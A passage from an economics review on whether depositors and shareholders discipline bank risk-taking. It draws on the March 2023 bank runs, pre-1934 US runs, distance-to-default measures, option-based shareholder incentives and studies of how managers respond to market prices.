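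A single bank may be unusual, so Martin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the quarterly reports of all American banks from 2000 to 2016, when 2,358 banks faced similar regulatory action. Afterwards these banks relied less on term deposits above $250,000 and more on smaller ones, particularly those between $100,000 and $250,000. They also took more money through listing services. The detailed data begin only in 2010 and 2011, so these results rest on 807 and 559 of the banks respectively. Among 19 banks with more than $5 billion in assets, one-year deposit rates rose by 41 basis points relative to the national average, almost exactly to the legal limit.

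Some of this shift reflects the regulators' rules, which barred many of these banks from raising money through deposit brokers and so pushed them towards other sources. The limit on deposit rates might also restrain banks more when interest rates are higher, a question Martin and colleagues left open. Short-term rates were close to zero throughout the failed bank's final year, when deposit rates differed little from bank to bank and an extra 75 basis points was a large advantage. But even under these restrictions, banks that the public knew to be in trouble could raise insured money.

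The effect of insurance is easier to see in Denmark, where the government temporarily insured all deposits without limit during the financial crisis. In research that Correia and colleagues describe, deposits then flowed disproportionately to weaker banks with riskier loans, which went on lending to less productive and riskier firms. When the government restored the limit, the large, systemically important banks benefited most, while smaller ones lost funding and cut their lending. This last result is a problem for market discipline, because depositors with money at risk may move it to the bank they expect the government to rescue, even if another bank takes less risk.

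### The runs of March 2023

A bank needs time to find new depositors. The failed bank in Martin's study had a year, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about a day. SVB, a Californian bank that served technology companies and their investors, had bought large amounts of long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

- **December 31, 2022:** SVB's unrealized losses on its securities stand at 104% of its tier 1 capital, the regulators' core measure of a bank's capital, by the reckoning of the FDIC (2024).
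- **March 8, 2023:** SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities it has sold, and a plan to raise new equity.
- **March 9:** Customers try to withdraw $42 billion, a figure from the state regulator that appears in Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank*.
- **March 10:** California's regulator closes SVB, and the FDIC takes control. Withdrawals from other banks jump after the announcement.
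- **March 12:** Regulators close Signature Bank in New York, and the government guarantees all deposits at both banks.
- **March 16:** Eleven large banks agree to deposit $30 billion with First Republic, a San Francisco bank that is also losing deposits.
- **May 1:** First Republic fails.

In *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, an FDIC staff study, Chu, Frazier and colleagues (2026) traced these runs through the three banks' transaction records. The table gives some of their main figures, as Banking Dive and American Banker's *FDIC* reported them. "Top depositors" are the largest 0.5% of each bank's depositors, with a cut-off of $49 million at SVB, $16 million at Signature and $6 million at First Republic.

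| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 76% | 74% |
| Share of deposits held by top depositors | 39% | 62% | 50% |
| Share of March 6 deposits lost in the main run, March 9–14 | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| Share of top depositors who ran | 74% | 65% | 74% |

The period used for the main run extends past the closure of SVB and Signature, so the figures for those two banks may include money that left after the FDIC took over. First Republic's deposits fell by 36% between March 7 and March 17, but American Banker reports that they would have fallen by nearly 54% without the money from other banks.

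Most of the outflow at each bank happened within three business days, and on some days more than a fifth of the deposits left. Fully insured retail customers mostly stayed. But insurance was only part of the explanation. The largest depositors at SVB and Signature were more likely to run even after Chu and colleagues allowed for how much of their money was uninsured. Many companies emptied the accounts they used for day-to-day business, including some that insurance probably covered. Customers with long relationships were less likely to leave, but this mattered much less than being large or uninsured.

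Uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature had good reason to worry. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses they would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). But SVB's customers did not run until more than two months after its unrealized losses had matched its core capital, and they then left so quickly that managers had no time to address the risk.

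### Which banks did depositors run on?

Other banks besides SVB and Signature suffered runs that week. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records of payments between banks to find them. They studied 663 banks that regularly sent money through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. They counted a bank as having a run if its net outflow on any day from March 9 to March 14 was more than five standard deviations above normal.

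Twenty-two banks met this test, and some lost the equivalent of 10% of their assets in a day. The average payment out of these banks rose sharply, while a separate system that handles mostly smaller payments showed nothing unusual, which suggests that the money came from a few large depositors rather than many small ones. Nineteen of the 22 had a run on Monday, March 13, the day after the government guaranteed deposits at SVB and Signature.

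Banks with less capital, or with more uninsured deposits held by fewer depositors, were more likely to suffer a run, so depositors were partly fleeing weak banks. But many banks with worse balance sheets did not suffer runs. Runs were also much more likely at publicly traded banks than at private banks in the same condition, though depositors responding only to risk would have treated the two alike. Cipriani and colleagues took this difference as a sign that large depositors were reacting to a signal they could all see at once.

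The banks that survived did so mainly by borrowing. All of the run banks borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, cooperative lenders that Congress set up to fund mortgage lending, and some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. They generally did not sell securities. By the end of June 2023 the average survivor had recovered its lost deposits relative to other banks, but was paying much higher interest to keep them. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that these banks eventually replaced their lost uninsured deposits with insured ones. Martin found the same pattern at a slowly failing bank, whereas these banks had survived a fast run. The higher interest penalized the banks, but their new insured depositors had much less reason to monitor them.

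Chang, Cheng and Hong (2023) studied 179 regional American banks in *The Fundamental Role of Uninsured Depositors in the Regional Banking Crisis*. They found that banks with more uninsured deposits were riskier even in the five years before 2022, judging by how much their share prices moved. If uninsured depositors restrained risk, these banks might have been safer instead. They were also more profitable and paid their executives more, but their capital ratios did not reflect the extra risk. Their greater exposure to commercial loans mattered at least as much as their holdings of securities.

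Chang and colleagues explain this with a model in which large depositors are also borrowers. A technology company, for example, wants a bank that understands its business well enough to lend to it, and keeps its cash there. Banks that are good at judging risky projects make more risky loans and attract more of these customers. On this view, the depositors don't mind the bank's risk-taking because they chose the bank partly for its willingness to make risky loans.

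The finding can't rule out discipline, because the same banks might have taken even more risk with insured funding. But it makes the deposit outflows of 2022 and 2023 harder to interpret. In the model, higher interest rates make risky projects less attractive and a specialized bank less useful, so some of its depositors move elsewhere even if they don't fear losing money. The researchers calculate that a four-point rise in rates could cut uninsured deposits by 12 percentage points at the bank with the most of them. Simply comparing deposit outflows with bank risk would make these withdrawals look like discipline.

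### What runs looked like before deposit insurance

Deposit insurance and emergency lending protect modern depositors, so the best place to see how depositors act without that protection is the United States before 1934. Correia, Luck and Verner (*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, 2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. They could match the runs to balance sheets for nationally chartered banks.

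Runs were more likely at weak banks, but rare even there. *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) summarizes research that gave each bank a single score based on its capital, profitability and reliance on expensive funding. A bank in the weakest tenth had nearly a 1% chance of a run in any year, against about 0.25% for a strong bank.

Whether a bank survived a run depended much more on its condition. When banks in the weakest tenth suffered a run, 59% failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom did. Strong banks often survived by visibly paying out cash, borrowing from other banks or raising new equity. Others stopped withdrawals while examiners checked their books. Of the 53 runs that the researchers found had begun with misinformation or confusion, only 11% ended in failure, generally at banks that turned out to be weak or fraudulent.

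So runs were a crude way of finding weak banks, but once a run had started, it tested a bank fairly well. This offers limited reassurance to anyone who wants depositors to prevent failures, because fewer than one in five of the 10,341 bank failures recorded in the same newspapers involved a reported run. The newspapers certainly missed some runs, especially at small banks. In the balance-sheet data that Correia and colleagues use in their review, more than half of the national banks that failed between 1880 and 1934 had lost over 7.5% of their deposits since their last regular report. But that measure can include slow withdrawals over many months.

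Five years before they failed, the failed banks usually already had less capital and more bad loans than the survivors, and relied more on expensive borrowing. Their condition then steadily worsened. Published accounts predicted failures well even though depositors had no insurance, so Correia and colleagues concluded that many depositors were "sleepy", meaning slow to react to available information. Deposits did leave gradually, and weak banks replaced them by borrowing at higher rates, which added to their losses.

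Creditors' recoveries also suggest that runs came late. For every $100 that a failed national bank owed, its assets eventually brought in $75 on average, and $72 when large outflows preceded the failure. If depositors had forced banks to close as soon as their assets no longer covered their debts, creditors should have recovered nearly everything.

That inference depends on how much value the closure destroyed. If a receiver could get only 80% of what the assets were worth in an open bank, a recovery of 75 implies that they had been worth about 94, and the average bank was only slightly insolvent when it closed. Correia and colleagues calculate that even with a 20% loss, which they consider extreme, runs on solvent banks account for at most 22% of failures before deposit insurance. With no loss, the share is 8%.

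### Can depositors leave early without closing the bank?

Correia and colleagues use a simple model to show why early withdrawals are hard to use as a gentle warning. In it, a bank has 10 in cash and 90 in loans, funded by 90 of uninsured deposits and 10 of equity. If the depositors wait, the bank can repay them all as long as its loans turn out to be worth at least 80.

If depositors ask for more than 10 at once, the bank runs out of cash and has to close. If closing it destroys a tenth of the loans' value, the loans must be worth at least 88.9 beforehand for everyone to get their money back, since nine-tenths of 88.9 is 80. When the loans are worth between 80 and 88.9, the bank is solvent, but its survival depends on what depositors expect one another to do. A depositor has no need to leave if the others stay, but does better to withdraw early if they are leaving. A loss of just over 1%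 on the loans puts the bank in this range.

Depositors who withdraw while such a bank can still be saved may therefore cause it to fail. If they wait until the loans are worth less than 80, the bank is already insolvent and has no prudent option left. Sleepy depositors make a needless run less likely, because the bank stays open as long as no more than 10 of deposits leave, but they also let an insolvent bank keep operating.

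Term deposits can in principle put steadier pressure on a bank, because they mature on different dates and worried depositors can decline to renew them without emptying the bank in a week. This is roughly what happened to the uninsured certificates at Martin's bank in 2007 and 2008. But a bank can most easily replace lost deposits with new insured money when the losses are gradual. American banks now usually close because a supervisor decides to close them. Since the FDIC began, failing banks have typically lost only about 2% of their deposits just before failure, compared with 14% in the decades before.

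The threat of withdrawals can still deter banks from taking risks even if depositors leave late, and some economists think the fear of a run is part of the reason banks take deposits that customers can withdraw on demand. The best evidence of deterrence in Correia's review comes from American states that experimented with deposit insurance before 1933. During the farming boom of the First World War, insured banks expanded their deposits and lending while letting their cash and capital buffers shrink. When farm prices fell after the war, these banks suffered heavy losses and many failed. The comparison with other states shows that banks took more risk once their depositors had less to lose, which is closer to evidence of depositors' influence than any count of runs. However, states that chose to insure deposits may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

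## Do share prices warn of trouble, and do shareholders want less risk?

Uninsured depositors often leave too late to change how a bank behaves. Shareholders might react sooner, since they lose money first and can sell on any trading day. Share prices are also available for more of the industry than bond prices are. In mid-1998, about 26% of American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) had publicly traded shares, and only 3.5% had traded debt (Krainer and Lopez, 2004, *Using Securities Market Information for Bank Supervisory Monitoring*). The companies with traded shares held about 85% of the industry's assets.

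A share price can be a useful warning even if investors don't want a safer bank. Share prices have tended to fall before supervisors downgraded a bank, but they have also produced many false alarms, and they gave little warning of the runs of March 2023. Shareholders have often favored more risk, especially where they had real power over managers.

### Distance to default

A share price alone is a poor measure of danger. It can rise because a bank has become more profitable, or because the bank is taking more risk at its creditors' expense. Distance to default gets around this by combining the market value of the shares with their volatility and the bank's debts. It measures how many standard deviations separate the bank's assets from the level at which they would no longer cover what it owes:

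*distance to default = [ln(V ÷ D) + (r − σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)*

Here V is the market value of the assets, D is the debt, r is the risk-free interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility of the assets, and T is the time until the debt falls due, which analysts usually set at one year. The first half of the formula is roughly the percentage by which the assets could fall before the bank became insolvent. The second half is how much the assets typically move over time T.

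Nobody can observe V or σ directly, because most bank loans don't trade. Analysts infer them from the share price and its volatility, using Robert Merton's option-pricing model from the 1970s. They can estimate them more simply for banks that are far from failure. The assets of such a bank are worth about as much as its shares and debt together, and their volatility is about equal to the volatility of the shares multiplied by the shares' fraction of that total.

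Suppose a bank's shares are worth 10, it owes 90, and its share price has a yearly volatility of 30%. Its assets are then worth about 100, with a volatility of about 3%. Ignoring interest, the distance to default is (0.105 − 0.0005) ÷ 0.03, or about 3.5. If the shares fall to 6 and their volatility rises to 50%, the full model gives a distance of about 2.0. If asset returns follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, the chance of insolvency at the end of the year rises from about 0.02% to 2.3%. If the shares instead stay at 10 but their volatility doubles to 60%, the distance drops to about 1.6.

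Large losses happen more often than a bell curve implies, so the measure is better for ranking banks than for calculating the odds that one will fail. It also relies on volatility estimated from recent share returns, which falls during a long calm spell and makes every bank look safer. Crockett described this problem with market signals.

### Did investors or supervisors know first?

In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) compared supervisors' confidential ratings of large American bank holding companies with bond and stock market indicators, including abnormal stock returns and changes in large shareholdings. They checked which assessments best predicted later changes in performance, such as a rise in bad loans.

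Supervisors were generally less accurate than either market, except when examiners had recently inspected the bank. This exception fits the earlier evidence that examiners learn things investors don't know, but that this knowledge goes out of date. The published version was more cautious than Berger and colleagues' 1998 draft, which had called supervisors "much less accurate overall".

Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had information that would have improved the other's forecasts, but supervisors' assessments and stock market indicators were largely unrelated. Berger and colleagues suggested that differing incentives might explain some of this. A supervisor mainly wants to know whether the bank will fail, while a shareholder also cares how much it will earn if it survives.

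Krainer and Lopez (2003), in *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?*, looked at how share prices moved before supervisors changed a rating. They used 813 ratings that the Federal Reserve gave to listed bank holding companies between 1990 and 1999. For each company they calculated abnormal returns, the part of its share returns that changes in the stock market and in short-term interest rates could not explain.

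Before the 85 downgrades, the shares did worse than expected. The shortfall was statistically significant as early as ten months ahead and averaged 15% by three months after the inspection. Before the 139 upgrades, the shares did better than expected from twelve months ahead, and the gap grew to more than 13%. When the rating stayed the same, the shares did not move significantly on average. In a smaller sample of companies with traded bonds, credit spreads rose by about 100 basis points before downgrades.

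Part of investors' large apparent lead over supervisors in these results comes from the timing of inspections. Krainer and Lopez used only inspections that were at least a year apart. If a bank's loans went bad two months after an inspection, its shares could fall at once, but its rating could not change for at least another ten months. Krainer and Lopez also looked back at share prices from rating changes they already knew about, whereas a supervisor has to decide from a fall in the share price whether the bank is in trouble.

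Their second test was closer to the task supervisors face. They built one model that forecast ratings from supervisory data, such as a company's previous rating, bad loans, earnings and capital, and another that added share returns and bond spreads. Over 2,940 inspections, the two models were about equally accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. But each correctly forecast some downgrades that the other missed. The table shows what supervisors would have gained by also following up the downgrades that only the larger model forecast.

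| Time before the rating | Increase in downgrades correctly forecast | Extra correct forecasts compared with extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters | 9% | 1 to 4 |
| Three quarters | 38% | 5 to 2 |
| Two quarters | 51% | 19 to 3 |
| One quarter | 37% | 4 to 1 |

Supervisors would therefore have had to make four unnecessary inspections to catch one more downgrade a year ahead. Krainer and Lopez thought this could still be worthwhile, because missing a bank in trouble may cost far more than inspecting a sound one. The trade-off is much better a quarter ahead, but supervisors then have less time to act.

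*Financial Market Signals and Banking Supervision* (2006), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, doubted that markets would regularly find problems at traditional banks before supervisors did. Supervisors have confidential information and, at the very largest banks, full-time staff on site. On this view, prices are useful mainly because they can reinforce what supervisors learn from other sources.

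### Why shares give earlier warnings than bonds

Gropp, Vesala and Vulpes (2006), in *Equity and Bond Market Signals as Leading Indicators of Bank Fragility*, compared distance to default with subordinated debt spreads at banks in the European Union. No bank in their data had formally gone bankrupt, so they treated a bank as having failed on the date Fitch cut its rating of the bank's own strength to C or below. In most cases a public rescue or a major restructuring followed.

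Distance to default signalled trouble 6 to 18 months ahead, while spreads were informative only when trouble was close. Krainer and Lopez found a similar pattern in the United States, where share prices were more informative about companies far from default and bond prices about companies near it.

Shareholders lose money before creditors do, which explains the difference. If a bank has assets of 110 and debts of 90, a loss of 5 falls entirely on shareholders. Bondholders still expect full repayment, so the bond spread hardly changes. If assets have already fallen to 91, a loss of 5 costs shareholders 1 and creditors 4. A supervisor who watches only bond spreads, as many proposals around 2000 envisaged, would therefore miss the earlier warning from share prices.

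Gropp and colleagues also found that spreads predicted trouble less well at banks that investors expected a government to rescue. Share prices should be less affected by such expectations, because rescues usually protect creditors more fully than shareholders. But even combined, the market signals added only a little to what the banks' accounts already showed.

### What share prices missed in 2023

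The runs of March 2023 are a harder test because the weaknesses behind them were visible long beforehand. Liberty Street Economics' *Reading the Panic* (2025) shows that, in public data from the first quarter of 2022, the banks that later failed or suffered downgrades had the highest levels of both uninsured deposits and unrealized losses on securities.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar (2025), in *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run*, studied 282 listed banks, excluding those that failed in March, to see when investors turned their attention to bank risk. They calculated the daily difference in share returns between banks with the most uninsured deposits and banks with the least. They then measured how closely each bank's shares moved with this difference, after allowing for movements in the wider stock market. A close link meant investors were treating the bank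 as exposed to the same risk. They repeated the analysis for unrealized losses.

The average link was indistinguishable from zero for both weaknesses in January and February 2023, but clearly positive for both between March 1 and May 5. Investors had been paying some attention, since a similar measure based on low cash holdings was already significant before the run.

Even during the run, the link became significantly stronger at fewer than a third of the banks that had not been downgraded. Balance sheets from late 2022 hardly predicted which banks these would be. News coverage seems to have mattered more. On days when more articles about a bank appeared, its shares moved more closely with those of the vulnerable group, whether or not its accounts were worse than average.

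Seay and Kimble (2025), in *Pricing Tail Risks*, tested whether the shares of weaker banks fell further than those of other banks. They compared the returns of 297 listed banks with an index of regional bank shares. From March 3 to March 8, the shares of banks with above-average uninsured deposits lagged by 0.6 percentage points, after allowing for size, earnings, previous returns and other differences. Shares lagged by a similar amount at banks whose core capital would have been less than 7% of risk-weighted assets if they had recognized all the losses on their loans and securities. Both estimates are only weakly significant. Banks with both weaknesses showed no additional lag.

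That is a serious omission, because the combination made SVB so fragile. A bank can hold a government bond that has lost value until it matures, and then receive the full amount. If its depositors leave first, it may have to sell the bond at a loss. Each weakness makes the other more dangerous, so investors should penalize a bank with both by more than the sum of the separate penalties.

Seay and Kimble also captured this interaction in a single ratio. They added each bank's cash to the securities it could sell without breaching its capital requirement, and divided the total by the funding that could leave quickly. Shares in the quarter of banks with the lowest ratios did no worse than the rest up to March 8, but lagged by 1.2 points over the next two days and by 4.7 points between March 10 and May 31. This is better evidence of a change in investors' attention than the simpler test, in which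 the extra penalty for having both weaknesses after March 8 only canceled out positive estimates for each weakness alone.

The two studies looked at different dates, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether investors had noticed anything before SVB collapsed. Seay and Kimble's "before" period is March 3 to 8, which Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues count as part of the run. Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms, announced on March 8 that it would close. Investors could have ignored these risks in January and February and then begun to mark down vulnerable banks in the first week of March.

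The studies also measured different things. If investors had marked down banks with many uninsured deposits during 2022 and learned nothing new about them in January, share prices would already reflect the risk, but daily returns might show no link with it. So the absence of a link in early 2023 doesn't prove that prices had ignored the risk. The studies also defined losses differently, since Seay and Kimble included loans and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues counted only securities. An earlier study by Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer, which averaged the effects over February and March, found that investors had anticipated the risk from uninsured deposits but not from unrealized losses.

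Neither main study found a warning that supervisors could have used. A shortfall of 0.6 points a few days before a run is too small to stand out from ordinary share price movements and leaves almost no time to respond.

Government support soon affected the signals from share prices as well. On March 12 the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend to banks against the face value of their securities, even if the market value was lower. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that investors then became less sensitive to uninsured deposits and unrealized losses at the banks that stood to gain most. The expectation of a rescue affects share prices less than bond prices, but it does affect them.

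### Equity as an option on the bank's assets

Better warnings would not necessarily make shareholders favor caution. Their claim works like a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect buy the bank's assets by paying off its debts. If the value of the assets, V, exceeds the debts, D, they keep the difference. If V is less than D, they can walk away and others bear the shortfall. Their payoff is therefore the larger of V − D and zero.

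An option becomes more valuable when its underlying asset becomes more volatile, which is why shareholders gained from the gamble in the first section's balance-sheet example. But the strength of shareholders' incentive to take risk depends heavily on how much equity the bank has.

If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 96 due in a year, and we again ignore interest, the option model values its equity at about 4.1 when asset volatility is 3%. Doubling volatility to 6% raises that value to about 4.9, a gain of nearly a fifth. If the debts are only 85, the equity is worth 15.0 at either level of volatility, and doubling volatility adds less than 0.01. Shareholders of this second bank would bear almost all of the extra losses, so they have very little to gain by shifting risk to creditors.

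Shareholders' interests can therefore change even when the shareholders stay the same. Owners who saw no benefit in gambling when their bank had 15 of equity may want to gamble once most of that equity is gone.

### Why a valuable franchise encourages caution

Shareholders may have more to lose than the option model allows for, because much of a bank's franchise value disappears if the bank fails. Franchise value is what the owners can expect to earn if the bank stays in business, thanks to loyal customers, a valuable license or limited competition.

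In the first section's example, shareholders gained 3 on average from a gamble that left the bank's assets at either 110 or 90, with equal probability. Suppose they also have a franchise worth 8, which they lose if the assets fall to 90. The gamble now costs them 4 in expected franchise value, more than the 3 they gain. With a franchise worth 4, the expected cost is only 2, so the gamble is worth taking. Shareholders break even when the franchise is worth 6.

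Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) applied this idea to the United States. Restrictions on competition had protected banks' profits. As legislators relaxed these restrictions, franchises lost value and bankers had less reason to be careful with insured money. Keeley measured franchise value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid lower interest on large, uninsured certificates of deposit, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

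Well-run banks may have been both more valuable and safer, so the comparison doesn't prove that a valuable franchise made banks cautious. But Keeley's argument helps explain why few banks failed for several decades after deposit insurance began in the 1930s, and why many more failed in the 1980s. The insurance gave bankers an incentive to gamble throughout, but for much of that time they also had a profitable business to protect.

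### What powerful owners wanted

Managers are often more cautious than diversified shareholders. Their jobs, reputations and much of their wealth depend on one bank, while an investor with shares in fifty companies loses little if one fails. If shareholders restrain risk, banks where they have more power should be safer.

Luc Laeven and Ross Levine found the opposite in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking* (2009). They collected data on who owned the largest listed banks in 48 countries. They measured safety with the z-score, which adds a bank's return on assets to its ratio of equity to assets and divides the sum by the volatility of its return. A bank with a higher score could absorb a larger fall in profits. Banks with a large owner who was entitled to a substantial share of the profits tended to have lower scores, and so to be riskier.

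They also found that the effect of regulation depended on ownership. Generous deposit insurance went with more risk at banks that had a powerful owner, but not at banks with widely dispersed shareholders. The option argument predicts this, since someone must have both the incentive and the power to exploit the insurance. But investors who like risk may choose to buy large stakes in risky banks, so the direction of cause is less certain than the association.

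*The credit crisis around the globe* (2012), by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, compared the share returns of large banks in many countries during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, judged by conventional standards such as independence from management, had lower returns. Beltratti and Stulz concluded that poor governance, in the usual sense, had not made the crisis worse.

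They also found that the banks that held up better had earned lower returns just before the crisis. In 2006 the stock market was rewarding some of the banks that later lost the most, so a manager who used the share price as a guide would have been misled.

Poor returns in a crisis don't show that shareholders wanted their banks to take so much risk, because boards may have approved strategies that looked profitable and prudent on the information they had. But the finding is evidence against the idea that banks would have been safer if their managers had served shareholders more faithfully.

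### Did chief executives have enough of their own money at stake?

After the crisis, many critics blamed pay that rewarded bankers for short-term profits. If that was the main problem, banks whose chief executives owned a lot of shares should have done better. René Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach tested this in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (2011) by comparing American banks' performance in the crisis with their chief executives' incentives in 2006.

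Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better, and some evidence suggests they did worse. Larger cash bonuses and more share options did not predict worse performance. The average chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Chief executives generally did not sell their shares before the crisis, so they lost very large sums.

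For many of the banks, this makes it less likely that executives deliberately gambled at creditors' expense, since anyone who knew their bank was heading for disaster would presumably have sold their shares. These executives more likely shared the market's view that the risks were modest. In that case, a larger personal stake would not have helped, because it gives managers a reason to avoid only the risks they can see.

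Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann objected in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that executives' final losses give an incomplete picture. They studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. From 2000 to 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion through cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. They lost heavily on the shares they still held, but they had already gained a great deal from the years of high profits, so their pay could have encouraged excessive risk even if they didn't expect a collapse. Evidence from two firms can't settle the matter for the whole industry, but it shows why holding shares at the end doesn't prove that executives had good incentives all along.

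### When shareholders could lose more than their investment

Limited liability gives equity its option-like payoff, but bank shareholders have not always had it. Under American laws of 1863 and 1864, shareholders in a failed national bank could have to pay an additional amount, up to the face value of their shares. Many states applied this "double liability" to the banks they chartered. Congress began to abolish it for national banks in 1933, in the same law that created federal deposit insurance.

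The earlier gamble shows how such a rule changes incentives. If shareholders still received 14 when the assets reached 110 but had to pay in 4 when they fell to 90, their average payoff would be 5 instead of 7. That is only 1 more than the 4 they had without the gamble. If they had to cover the creditors' entire loss of 6, the average would be 4, and they would gain nothing by gambling.

Benjamin Esty tested the effect in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (1998), using data on state and national banks from around 1900. Banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets and were less likely to buy more risky assets when their net worth fell. The second result is especially useful because a fall in net worth should tempt shareholders with limited liability to gamble.

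Richard Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) compared state-chartered banks in states with different shareholder liability rules. Double liability was associated with less risk-taking in fairly stable times, but Grossman found no such effect in periods of widespread distress. States chose their own rules, so other differences between them could explain some of these patterns.

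*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, comes closer to showing cause and effect by comparing bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws there had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts of family wealth at risk because of their wedding dates. Banks run by the better-protected men had higher leverage and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife was relatively wealthy.

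These bankers managed their banks and knew what was in them, but outside shareholders might not, however much they stood to lose. Shareholders in the City of Glasgow Bank had unlimited liability, and its failure in 1878 ruined most of them. The directors had been falsifying the accounts for years. Liability gives investors a strong reason to watch a bank, but it can't make up for false information. Thousands of American banks also failed in the 1920s and early 1930s, when double liability was still widespread.

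### When a falling share price restrains a bank

A falling share price is most likely to make a bank more careful when the bank still has plenty of equity and a valuable franchise, because its owners then bear most of any further losses. Managers who hold shares lose money too, and a low price can lead to a takeover or make it easier for the board to dismiss managers. If the shares fell because investors think the bank's strategy is reckless, managers can also hope to raise the price by changing course.

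Once a bank has lost most of its equity, reducing risk won't bring the money back, and the obvious remedy, raising new equity, may be a bad deal for existing shareholders. Suppose a bank owes 96, and its assets are equally likely to end the year at 104 or 90. The shareholders' stake is worth 4 on average. If they put in another 6 as cash, the assets will be worth 110 or 96, and their stake will be worth 7 on average. They have paid 6 to gain 3. The other 3 goes to the creditors, who can now expect full repayment in either case. This problem, which economists call debt overhang, gives shareholders a reason to resist raising the equity that would make the bank safe, while the option-like payoff gives them a reason to gamble.

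The cause of a fall in the share price therefore matters as much as its size. When new competition destroys a bank's franchise or old loans go bad, the share price falls and the owners have less to lose. If insured depositors or creditors who expect a rescue keep lending to the bank, it can also fund risky investments. Pressure from the stock market may then push managers to take more risk.

During a run, a falling share price may stop managers from making the bank safer by raising equity. SVB's shares lost more than 60% of their value the day after it announced a plan to raise equity, and the bank closed before it could complete the sale. Depositors can also watch share prices, which may be one reason runs in March 2023 were more common at listed banks than at private banks in similar condition.

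Some surviving banks did respond to pressure. Seay and Kimble found that banks whose shares did worse after SVB's failure were more likely to expand their reciprocal deposits sharply in the following quarter. The link remained after they controlled for several measures of balance-sheet weakness. With reciprocal deposits, a bank splits a customer's large deposit among other banks in a network, so that each piece is below the insurance limit, and receives similar deposits in return. Like other shifts from uninsured to insured deposits, this made the banks less vulnerable to another run without requiring them to reduce the risk of their assets.

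## Do banks take less risk when investors object?

Investors often notice when a bank becomes riskier, but economists have found much less evidence that managers respond by taking less risk. The most direct test found no clear sign that American banks reduced their risk after their shares or bonds fell in price. Studies of subordinated debt have found more evidence that investors restrain banks, though mainly where creditors had real control over the bank or regulation was already strong.

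### Why influence is hard to measure

When managers don't respond to prices, it is hard to tell why, because researchers can't measure the actions that investors deterred. In a comment published with Bliss and Flannery's study, the economist Raghuram Rajan asked whether discipline has failed in such cases or worked "too well". For example, managers may never propose a merger if they expect it to make their company's shares fall sharply. Researchers see only the mergers that are announced. Managers rarely call these off, even though the acquirer's shares often fall, so the managers can look indifferent to investors.

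Prices also reflect what investors expect managers to do next. Suppose the same bad news would take 20% off a bank's shares if its managers did nothing, but only 5% if they fixed the problem. Shares will fall 5% at a bank where investors expect managers to fix the problem, and 20% at a bank where they expect managers to do nothing. A researcher would then find more corrective action after small falls than after large ones, and might wrongly conclude that managers ignore investors.

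Supervisors also respond to much of the same news, so a bank that raises capital after its shares fall may be obeying its examiners.

### Bliss and Flannery's test

Bliss and Flannery studied 107 American bank holding companies from 1986 to 1997. For each quarter, they compared a company's shares with the overall stock market, and its bonds with other bonds of similar rating and maturity, to remove general market movements that managers aren't responsible for. Shares and bonds moved in the same direction in only 55% of quarters, so shareholders and bondholders presumably wanted different things in many other quarters.

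They then followed 18 measures of what managers did. Most concerned leverage, such as issuing shares or subordinated debt, changing the dividend, or expanding the bank's assets. The rest covered the share of assets in securities, the number of employees and the use of uninsured funding. A simplified version of the test has two equations:

*action = a₀ + a₁ × (earlier fall in price) + a₂ × (other changes at the bank) + surprise*

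*return = b₀ + b₁ × surprise + b₂ × (other changes at the bank) + error*

The first equation tests whether managers are more likely to take an action after a bad quarter for investors. The "other changes" include recent movements in the bank's income, loans and bad debts, to separate investors' influence from managers' response to the bank's own condition. The second equation measures how the price moves when managers take the action unexpectedly, which indicates whether investors like it. Influence is beneficial if a₁ and b₁ have the same sign, because managers then respond to a fall by doing more of what investors want. If the signs differ, Bliss and Flannery call the influence perverse.

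Earlier returns helped predict 12 of the 18 actions. When both shares and bonds had done badly, banks were less likely to raise dividends and more likely to issue common stock. But they were also more likely to issue stock when both had done well, and overall the returns added little to what the other variables predicted.

The second equation produced even fewer clear results. Share prices reacted clearly to only three or four of the surprise actions, depending on the version of the test, and bond prices reacted weakly to one. None of the actions showed clear evidence of beneficial influence, and the few cases of influence that the standard tests detected seemed perverse.

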